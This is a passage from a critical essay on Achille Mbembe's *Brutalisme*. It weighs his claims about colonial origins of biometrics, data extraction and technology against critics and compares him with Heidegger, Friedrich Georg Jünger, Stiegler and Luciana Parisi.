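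European asylum law, not the match, determines what should happen to her. It usually makes the first country responsible, and police officers carry it out. The same match could just as well be used to reunite her with a brother who had registered in Hamburg. Many of the worst things in Mbembe's essay involve no data processing, and a fence can stop people whom nobody has identified. He writes of drownings, of children in cages, and of camps in the European Union that could hold 32,000 people in 2011 and 47,000 in 2016.

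Mbembe writes that a society that puts security first wants to know above all who intends to do what, "consciously or unconsciously". Fingerprints cannot reveal intentions, so officials turn to profiles and hold a traveller responsible for what similar people have done. He expects the practice to spread, and says it is "far from certain" that migrants will be the only ones harmed by it. Tranchant reports that the book already extends the term border-body to citizens who suffer violence from their own state.

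### Cause, shared structure or analogy?

The link between colonial rule and computation could mean that present techniques descend from colonial ones, that the two work in the same way whatever their origins, or that the analogy between them helps people notice things. Mbembe moves among these meanings without saying so, and each needs different evidence.

There is good evidence that biometrics descends from colonial administration. British officials in Bengal developed fingerprinting as an administrative tool, and Keith Breckenridge's *Biometric State* (2014), a history of fingerprint registration in South Africa, traces its spread from there. Edward Henry, who had run the police in Bengal, went to Johannesburg in 1900 to organise the force there. A year later he set up the fingerprint bureau at Scotland Yard, bringing the colonial technique back to Britain. In 1907 the Transvaal required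 its Asian residents to register their fingerprints, and Gandhi organised his first campaign of civil resistance against the law. The apartheid government later tried to collect the fingerprints of every African adult in one central bureau, but the paperwork overwhelmed the clerks.

Breckenridge's history also complicates Mbembe's. The apartheid bureau sought integral knowledge but largely failed to achieve it. Since the 1990s, South Africans have used digital fingerprints to collect pensions and welfare grants, which shows that a technique can outlast its colonial purpose. The evidence also covers only biometrics, whereas credit scoring grew out of consumer lending in the United States and video recommenders came from online commerce. Nolan Dennis describes the data-bodies that now govern people as "contiguous and continuous with colonial and racist techniques", but that claim would need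 separate evidence for each technique.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whom Mbembe cites, argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies now appropriate human life as data in much the way that colonisers appropriated land, by treating it as a raw material that is there for the taking. They compare the two in function and do not claim that data collection is as violent as conquest. Their comparison fits Mbembe's use of "extraction" for both minerals and data. It is weakest on loss, because a farmer no longer has the land a settler takes, while a woman whose phone reports her location still knows where she is. She loses control over what others do with the information, which is serious for an asylum seeker and often trivial for a shopper.

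The becoming-Black of the world needs more than this, because it is a claim that a condition is spreading. In *The becoming-black of the world?*, an essay on *Critique of Black Reason*, David Marriott calls it a bold claim that Mbembe never maps out. Mbembe also says that today's poor are worse off in one respect, since capital cannot even exploit them, and Marriott notices the odd consequence that this makes slavery sound like the better fate. Olla worries that talk of a general Black condition loses sight of racism that still singles out Black people.

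These objections are hard to answer if the thesis is about suffering or economic role. Slaveholders paid high prices for people and hunted them down when they fled, whereas European governments spend money to keep migrants away. A phone user is in neither position. But the enslaved worker and the migrant are both subject to people who decide about them by category and need not listen to their reply. The wrongly rejected tenant has a mild version of the same problem. The term "becoming-Black" hides how much the severity of this shared problem varies.

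### Who holds the instruments

Bernal's article responds to a lecture Mbembe gave in 2016, not to *Brutalisme*, but two of her criticisms apply to the book. The first is that he writes as though everyone shared equally in a global computational culture. She says the owners of digital technology are mainly in the United States and China. Much of the coltan in mobile phones comes from African mines, while the wealth ends up in places like Silicon Valley. This is extraction in the ordinary sense, and a stronger colonial parallel than most of what Mbembe says about data.

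Her second criticism is that he was too optimistic about digital technology in Africa. "What happens when necropolitics are digitized?" she asks, using his own term. She mentions reports that the Ethiopian government put spyware on the computers of Ethiopians in the United States, and describes how Eritrea's rulers keep most people offline. *Brutalisme* is much gloomier than the lecture, which partly answers her objection. But in these cases African governments are acting against their own citizens, which does not obviously fit an account of colonial methods spreading from Africa to the world. The omission is strange for the author of *De la postcolonie*. Bernal suggests that Africans, having lived under colonisers and despots, may bring important knowledge to struggles over digital rights.

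Okoth's 2025 assessment is less favorable. He finds the book rushed, with passages from earlier books repeated almost word for word, and he is astonished by how much Mbembe's project depends on the goodwill of the West. He reads the becoming-Black of the world more generously than Marriott does, as a question about how Black people survived being treated as things and what others could learn from it. He also mentions the "microworkers" in refugee camps, who do small online tasks for pay without being anyone's employees. Mbembe's categories do not quite fit these workers, who are surplus people no government wants but companies still use.

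## Mbembe compared with Heidegger, Friedrich Georg Jünger and Stiegler

Other writers complained before Mbembe that technology turns the world into raw material. The German poet and essayist Friedrich Georg Jünger did so in the 1940s and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger in the 1950s, and the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler was still revising the complaint when he died in 2020. They disagree about what causes the process, whom it harms and what anyone can do about it. Mbembe's answers differ from theirs mostly where he brings in race.

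### Debts and echoes

Of the three, Mbembe quotes only Jünger at length. In chapter 3 he quotes a passage from *The Failure of Technology* (published in German in 1946) in which Jünger compares the forces inside pipes, tanks and blast furnaces to prisoners who moan and shake their bars. Mbembe calls such features the "subsoil" of the algorithmic project of integral knowledge.

Chapter 1 begins by drawing on another thinker, the French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan. His "chains of gestures" are sequences of movements, such as the blows that turn a flint into a knife. Stiegler also drew on Leroi-Gourhan when he reworked Heidegger's ideas, as Gorny and Radman explain in *From Epiphylogenesis to General Organology*. "Epiphylogenesis" is Stiegler's name for the way people and their tools evolve together. A flint knife preserves something of its maker's gestures, so someone born centuries later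 can learn from it.

The evidence for a direct debt to Heidegger or Stiegler is thinner. None of the nineteen notes to the opening of chapter 3 cites either, although the last refers to a book by Yuk Hui for which Stiegler wrote the foreword. Chapter 1 sounds like Heidegger in places. Mbembe calls language humanity's dwelling, writes of "the truth of being", and calls an age "historial", a word French translators use for Heidegger's special sense of history. Coates (2025), who reviewed *Brutalism* together with *La communauté terrestre*, mentions Heidegger among Mbembe's newer interests. But anyone trained in Paris could have picked up this vocabulary second-hand. Hodge (2019), in *Inheriting the Question of Technology*, names Stiegler, Jacques Derrida, Dominique Janicaud and Jean-Luc Nancy as the writers who brought Heidegger's question into French theory. It is therefore safer to say that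 Mbembe resembles Heidegger or Stiegler than that they influenced him.

The same caution applies to a heading in Mbembe's introduction, "The pharmakon of the Earth". *Pharmakon* is Greek for both remedy and poison, and Stiegler built much of his later work on it. However, Derrida had already made the word famous in his essay "Plato's Pharmacy", and Mbembe titled a chapter of *Necropolitics* "Fanon's Pharmacy". Mbembe may also be applying the word to a continent, whereas Stiegler applies it to techniques. In a line that Tranchant quotes, Mbembe presents Africa as wounded and, "beyond the wound", as a reserve of power for everyone (own translation).

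### What drives the process

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, a 1953 lecture, Heidegger accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but he thinks this correct description misses what is most important. He gives the example of a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but now works for the timber industry, which supplies paper mills, which supply newspapers. Everything in the chain, including the forester, has become "standing-reserve", or stock ready to be ordered. Heidegger calls the way of seeing that makes things appear like this "enframing", and he insists that it is "nothing technological, nothing on the order of a machine".

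Heidegger's strongest argument is that nobody chose this way of seeing. A company's managers can decide whether to fell a forest, but they already see it as tonnes of wood before they decide. This is why he says in *The Question Concerning Technology* that modern technology is "no merely human doing". People who try to bring technology back under control share this way of seeing, because they too are looking for something to manage. Heidegger (1962) adds in *The Turning* that the danger is hard to notice because technology keeps looking like a tool in human hands.

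Jünger blames the machinery more directly. He contrasts mining, which only takes from the earth, with farming, which can return something to the soil. He also argues that labour-saving machines move work elsewhere, because each one needs ore, fuel, transport and repairs. Mbembe borrows Jünger's image of a machine whose hunger grows as it eats. Jünger's example is the plutonium works at Hanford, in the state of Washington, where visitors needed rubber gloves, masks and Geiger counters, and where waste would keep the land uninhabitable for thousands of years. The image fits Hanford and the electricity use of data centres well, but it fits data less well, because copying a record does not use it up.

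Stiegler's explanation is about memory and attention. In *Automatic Society* (2015) he argues that automation takes knowledge away from people, a process he calls proletarianisation. Workers lose their skills first, as when a weaver's skill passes into the loom. Consumers then lose the knowledge of how to live as industry decides what they will watch and want. Finally, even experts lose theoretical knowledge. Stiegler's favourite example was Alan Greenspan, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted to Congress in 2008 that he had found a flaw in his model of how markets work.

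Mbembe gives several answers. In chapter 1 he says that capitalism and technoscience were to be the "demiurges", or makers, of the fabricated world. A few lines later he says that technology has become the "ontological destiny" of all living things (own translations), which is much closer to Heidegger. In chapter 3 he writes of a will to power that humanity has never given up. These explanations call for different responses. A legislature can forbid companies to charge people on probation for their electronic bracelets, but no law can change an ontological destiny. Most of Mbembe's examples involve someone who could have decided otherwise.

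Hanford is a useful test of these explanations, although Mbembe does not use it as one. The American government built it to make plutonium for bombs, and the chemical company DuPont ran it during the war for a fee of one dollar. The Soviet Union built its own plutonium works, Mayak, and poured radioactive waste into the river Techa. Capitalism alone cannot explain both sites. Heidegger could say that each government saw the earth as stock, but he could say the same of any industrial state, including those that never built a bomb, so rivalry between the two armed states explains more.

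### Who burns first

Heidegger nearly always writes about "man". In a lecture in Bremen in 1949, he said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. His approach does the most harm here, because if only the way of seeing counts, it doesn't matter who the victims were or who killed them. Stiegler pays more attention to class, but in his account everyone loses knowledge in roughly the same way.

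Mbembe asks whose bodies provide the fuel. In chapter 1 he calls racialised bodies the firewood and coal of an immense fire. In his account, fines, prisons and blood-plasma companies capture the energy of people in a ghetto, which would otherwise disperse, and turn it into "work", as an engine does with heat. He calls this "thermopolitics". He uses the physics only as a metaphor, but it allows him to argue, as the other three writers do not, that a system can discard people and still exploit them.

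Mbembe could have used this approach on Jünger. Much of the uranium for the wartime American bomb programme came from Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Belgian Congo where Africans dug the ore. In the passage Mbembe takes from Jünger, the devastation begins in Washington State, and Mbembe doesn't trace it back to the Congo. The omission is odd because he had made this kind of connection before. Drabinski's (2013) notes on one of Mbembe's talks record his point that computers and phones are inseparable from violence in the Congo.

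### Reflection, therapy and repair

Heidegger hopes for a "free relationship" to technology, in which people use it without taking its way of seeing as the only one. He looks for help in art, because a poem or a temple also brings things into view, but without reducing them to resources to be ordered up. It is hard to see how a person with a rented bracelet could apply this advice. Heidegger would probably answer that the demand for a procedure is part of the problem. He may be right, but that answer doesn't help the person deal with the bracelet.

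Stiegler is more practical. If every technique is both remedy and poison, people have to work out a therapy for each one. Writing weakens memory, as Plato warned, but it also made Plato's philosophy available to people he never met. Stiegler wanted people to use the time that automation saves to recover knowledge, and proposed an income for those who did. In Saint-Denis, north of Paris, his group helped set up a clinic where parents, nursery staff and researchers together studied how screens were affecting small children.

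Mbembe's answer is repair. In chapter 1, he writes that ancient African thought treats the living world as a fabric still being made, which people can therefore mend. The aim is "to recompose the relation" (own translation), not to recover lost properties. He wants a pact of care that covers human beings and other species, beginning with a duty to return what was taken. He also adopts Kant's principle that a stranger has a right to visit any country without meeting hostility, because nobody originally had more right than anyone else to a particular part of the Earth.

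The return of African objects from European museums illustrates what Mbembe means by repair. In 2021 France gave back twenty-six works that its soldiers had looted in 1892 from the palaces of Abomey, in what is now Benin, but the kingdom that used them no longer exists. Ekotto explains that for Mbembe real restitution requires Europe to acknowledge its part in the loss of that world. In a passage that Okoth quotes in the London Review of Books, Mbembe goes further and says that Europe has taken things "that it can never give back". Repair in this sense depends a good deal on whether Europe is willing to tell the truth.

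It is at least better than the approach Mbembe attributes to Jünger, which is to protect nature with a museum taboo and fence off large parts of the landscape with barbed wire. Jünger may have meant this bitterly. Mbembe hates borders too much to want such fences. Majumder quotes Mbembe's own proposal for an "antimuseum", "an attic of the future" that would welcome things not yet born.

Bertocci complains that in much of *Brutalism* Mbembe treats existing technology only as domination, with no ambivalence. If so, Mbembe takes the word *pharmakon* but loses Stiegler's point. The complaint is fair to chapters 1 and 3 but less fair to his work as a whole, because in *The digital age erases the divide between humans and objects* (Mail & Guardian, 2017) he describes phones and computers as portable stores of knowledge that have changed how Africans write and imagine themselves. He also describes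 workshops in African cities where people take apart apparently worthless things and weld them into new ones. This is repair in the ordinary sense, and he acknowledges that people do it because they have to.

### Objects that bind

Mbembe's case for repair relies on what European anthropologists called animism, the belief that things as well as people have spirit or life. In the same newspaper article, he writes that old African cultures saw a tool or artefact as a flexible living being that acted on people as they acted on it, and a person as an assembly of many living elements, some borrowed from animals and plants. He thinks digital devices suit this outlook so well that precolonial Africa "was digital before the digital".

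The phrase is catchy but rather loose, since it rests on a shared emphasis on change and circulation. Ifá, the divination system of the Yoruba in West Africa, would be a stricter example. A diviner casts palm nuts or a chain to reach one of 256 figures, each made up of eight marks with two possible values, and then recites verses that belong to the figure. Mbembe might well approve of this use of calculation, which starts a conversation about somebody's troubles.

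In chapter 8, as Ekotto summarises it, African objects produce "binding energies" instead of automatism. Kongo power figures, the nail-studded carvings displayed in European museums, illustrate the idea, whether or not Mbembe had them in mind. People drove a nail or a blade into the figure to seal an agreement, so the object recorded their promise and bound them to it. An automatic door, by contrast, opens for anyone and requires nothing of them. But some modern objects also bind people, such as a shared family phone, and many old ones did not. If the difference lies in how people use objects, Mbembe's position is closer to Stiegler's than it first appears.

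Mbembe does not simply recommend a return to animism. *Meditation on the Second Creation* (2020) distinguishes an ancestral animism, governed by vital force, from a technological one, governed by artifice. The first tied life to air, water and common ground, while the second promises escape from the body through a screen. In the newspaper article he also worries that people are beginning to want the attributes of objects for themselves, which would further weaken the abolitionist's argument. He told Confavreux that returning to animism is risky while reason is under siege, so his rule is to criticise reason without making war on it.

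His defence of the incalculable would be stronger if he kept to that rule. He tells Confavreux that African metaphysics starts "from the certainty that the human is not just matter", but stating this certainty gives a materialist no reason to share it. A materialist could accept the more modest claim that no file contains everything that should count in a decision about someone.

Mbembe also risks sounding like the people he criticises. He objects to a form of reason that treats the world as a reservoir, yet he calls Africa "strength in reserve" and asks how to "free up these energies, these deposits of life" for the good of humanity. Heidegger's best-known example of standing-reserve is the Rhine, which a power station turns into a supplier of water pressure. Mbembe describes watching the Congo River at Kinshasa for two hours and feeling forces that perhaps nobody can tame. Downstream, the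 Inga dams have supplied power to the copper mines of Katanga since the 1980s, while most Congolese homes have no electricity. In *The Earthly Community*, Mbembe explains that by power he means a vital force and a capacity for resilience, not destruction. This clarifies his intention but does not distinguish his language from that of people who dam rivers.

### Which Africa?

Tranchant suspects that Mbembe invents an African tradition after the fact, to set against a Western philosophy of fixed substances. He says nobody would accept such sweeping descriptions of any other region's thought. They remind him of Placide Tempels, a Belgian missionary who in 1945 attributed a single philosophy to all Bantu-speaking peoples, and whose approach African philosophers have spent decades trying to get rid of.

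Mbembe's defenders have two replies. Okoth says that Mbembe's hostility to fixed identities grew out of that debate, in which the philosophers Paulin Hountondji and Marcien Towa rejected a collective African philosophy. Majumder says that Africa is a sign in Mbembe's work, something to think with, and that he is a universal thinker. Both may be right about his aims, but neither explains why he keeps writing "ancient African thought". Coates finds that his account of the Dogon of Mali in *La communauté terrestre* relies on colonial ethnography, and asks what "ancient" means there. If Africa is only a sign, the word "ancient" gives his argument unwarranted historical authority.

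Tranchant also objects that no particular politics follows from a view of what exists. He mentions the Charter of Kurukan Fuga, which tradition dates to the founding of the Mali Empire in the thirteenth century and which some people regard as an African declaration of human rights. The charter arranges society by rank. In the version that researchers compiled from oral tradition in the 1990s, one article forbids people to mistreat slaves and so accepts slavery. People can therefore believe that everything flows and still assign everyone a fixed place. The best reply is that Mbembe offers African metaphysics only as "another starting point", and qualifies even that with "perhaps". This is reasonable, but it means that the arguments for open borders and a democracy of the living must come from elsewhere. In chapter 1 they come largely from Kant and the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant.

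Ekotto criticises Mbembe for looking to Africa for answers without engaging deeply with the artists who are already working on them. She names the painter and collage artist Wangechi Mutu, the photographer Léonard Pongo and the novelist Akwaeke Emezi, among others. In his defence, Mbembe discusses the novelists Amos Tutuola and Sony Labou Tansi and calls art a reserve of life in an interview with Yala Kisukidi, which the journal Multitudes lists under *Tous les articles par Achille Mbembe*. But both writers died in the 1990s, and Ekotto is asking about the present. Taking her advice would also help him against Tranchant. Emezi's *Freshwater* is about a young woman who shares her body with several spirits from Igbo tradition. Readers can learn more about being a composite person from this portrayal of one people's tradition than from any sentence about ancient Africans.

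### Borrowing from the German right

Jünger wrote a nationalist manifesto in 1926, though he later fell out with the Nazis. Chapter 1 also quotes Ernst Niekisch, who wrote that technology devours people and uses their blood as a coolant. Niekisch was a "National Bolshevik" who wanted Germany to ally with Soviet Russia against the West, and the Nazis imprisoned him. Mbembe also alludes to *Storm of Steel*, the war memoir by Jünger's brother Ernst.

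Jünger and Niekisch noticed the harm industry did when many on the left were celebrating it, and their nationalism does not make them wrong. Mbembe also keeps some distance from them, remarking after he quotes Niekisch that we know all this and that it is not everything. Still, he is less careful with them than with the Nazi jurist Carl Schmitt. Ekotto notes that in chapter 2 Mbembe uses Schmitt's theory of land seizure while attacking its Eurocentrism. He makes no similar criticism of Jünger and Niekisch, though their picture of a machine that eats "man" leaves out both its owners and the colonies that supplied it. He hardly needed them for the image, since Césaire had already written of a machine that crushes and grinds peoples, and had said whose machine it was.

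*Les Cahiers noirs et leur combat contre la 'machination' juive* (Kellerer, 2015) examines the notebooks in which Heidegger connected "machination", his word for the rule of making and calculating, with Jews. One of the most influential critics of calculation thus treated it as a racial trait. Mbembe does not do this, but the example should make him wary of any scheme that assigns calculation to one part of humanity and vital force to another.

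### The machine as slave

The media theorist Luciana Parisi objects to a view these critics share, that machine reasoning is only mindless efficiency. In her half of *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics* (2021), written with Denise Ferreira da Silva, she argues that this view repeats an old judgement about slaves. Drawing on the scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, she says that nineteenth-century writers compared enslaved Black people with machines, which could carry out a task but supposedly never originate an idea. In her view, Heidegger and Stiegler leave the machine in the slave's position and overlook colonial history when they try to rescue thought by returning it to *poiesis*, human creative making. Her *Recursive philosophy and negative machines* (2022) extends the argument to philosophy itself, which she says has relied on the model of a "slave-machine".

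Parisi shares Mbembe's concern with race, so he cannot answer her by pointing to the colony, as he might answer Heidegger. Mbembe assumes that what is automatic does not think, both when he complains to Nilsen about algorithms replacing reason and when he praises African objects for not producing automatism. That assumption has become harder to defend now that AI systems write mathematical proofs.

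Parisi's history does not prove as much as she wants. Some people did describe slaves as machines, but that does not mean everyone who calls a machine mindless is thinking of slaves, and a pocket calculator really does not know what its sums are for. Making a risk score intelligent would not make it any fairer to a traveller at a border. Parisi is also much clearer about what she rejects than about the "alien" reasoning she hopes for. But her challenge exposes an odd gap in Mbembe's argument, because he is prepared to find life in a carved figure yet gives no reason for refusing to look for it in a computer.
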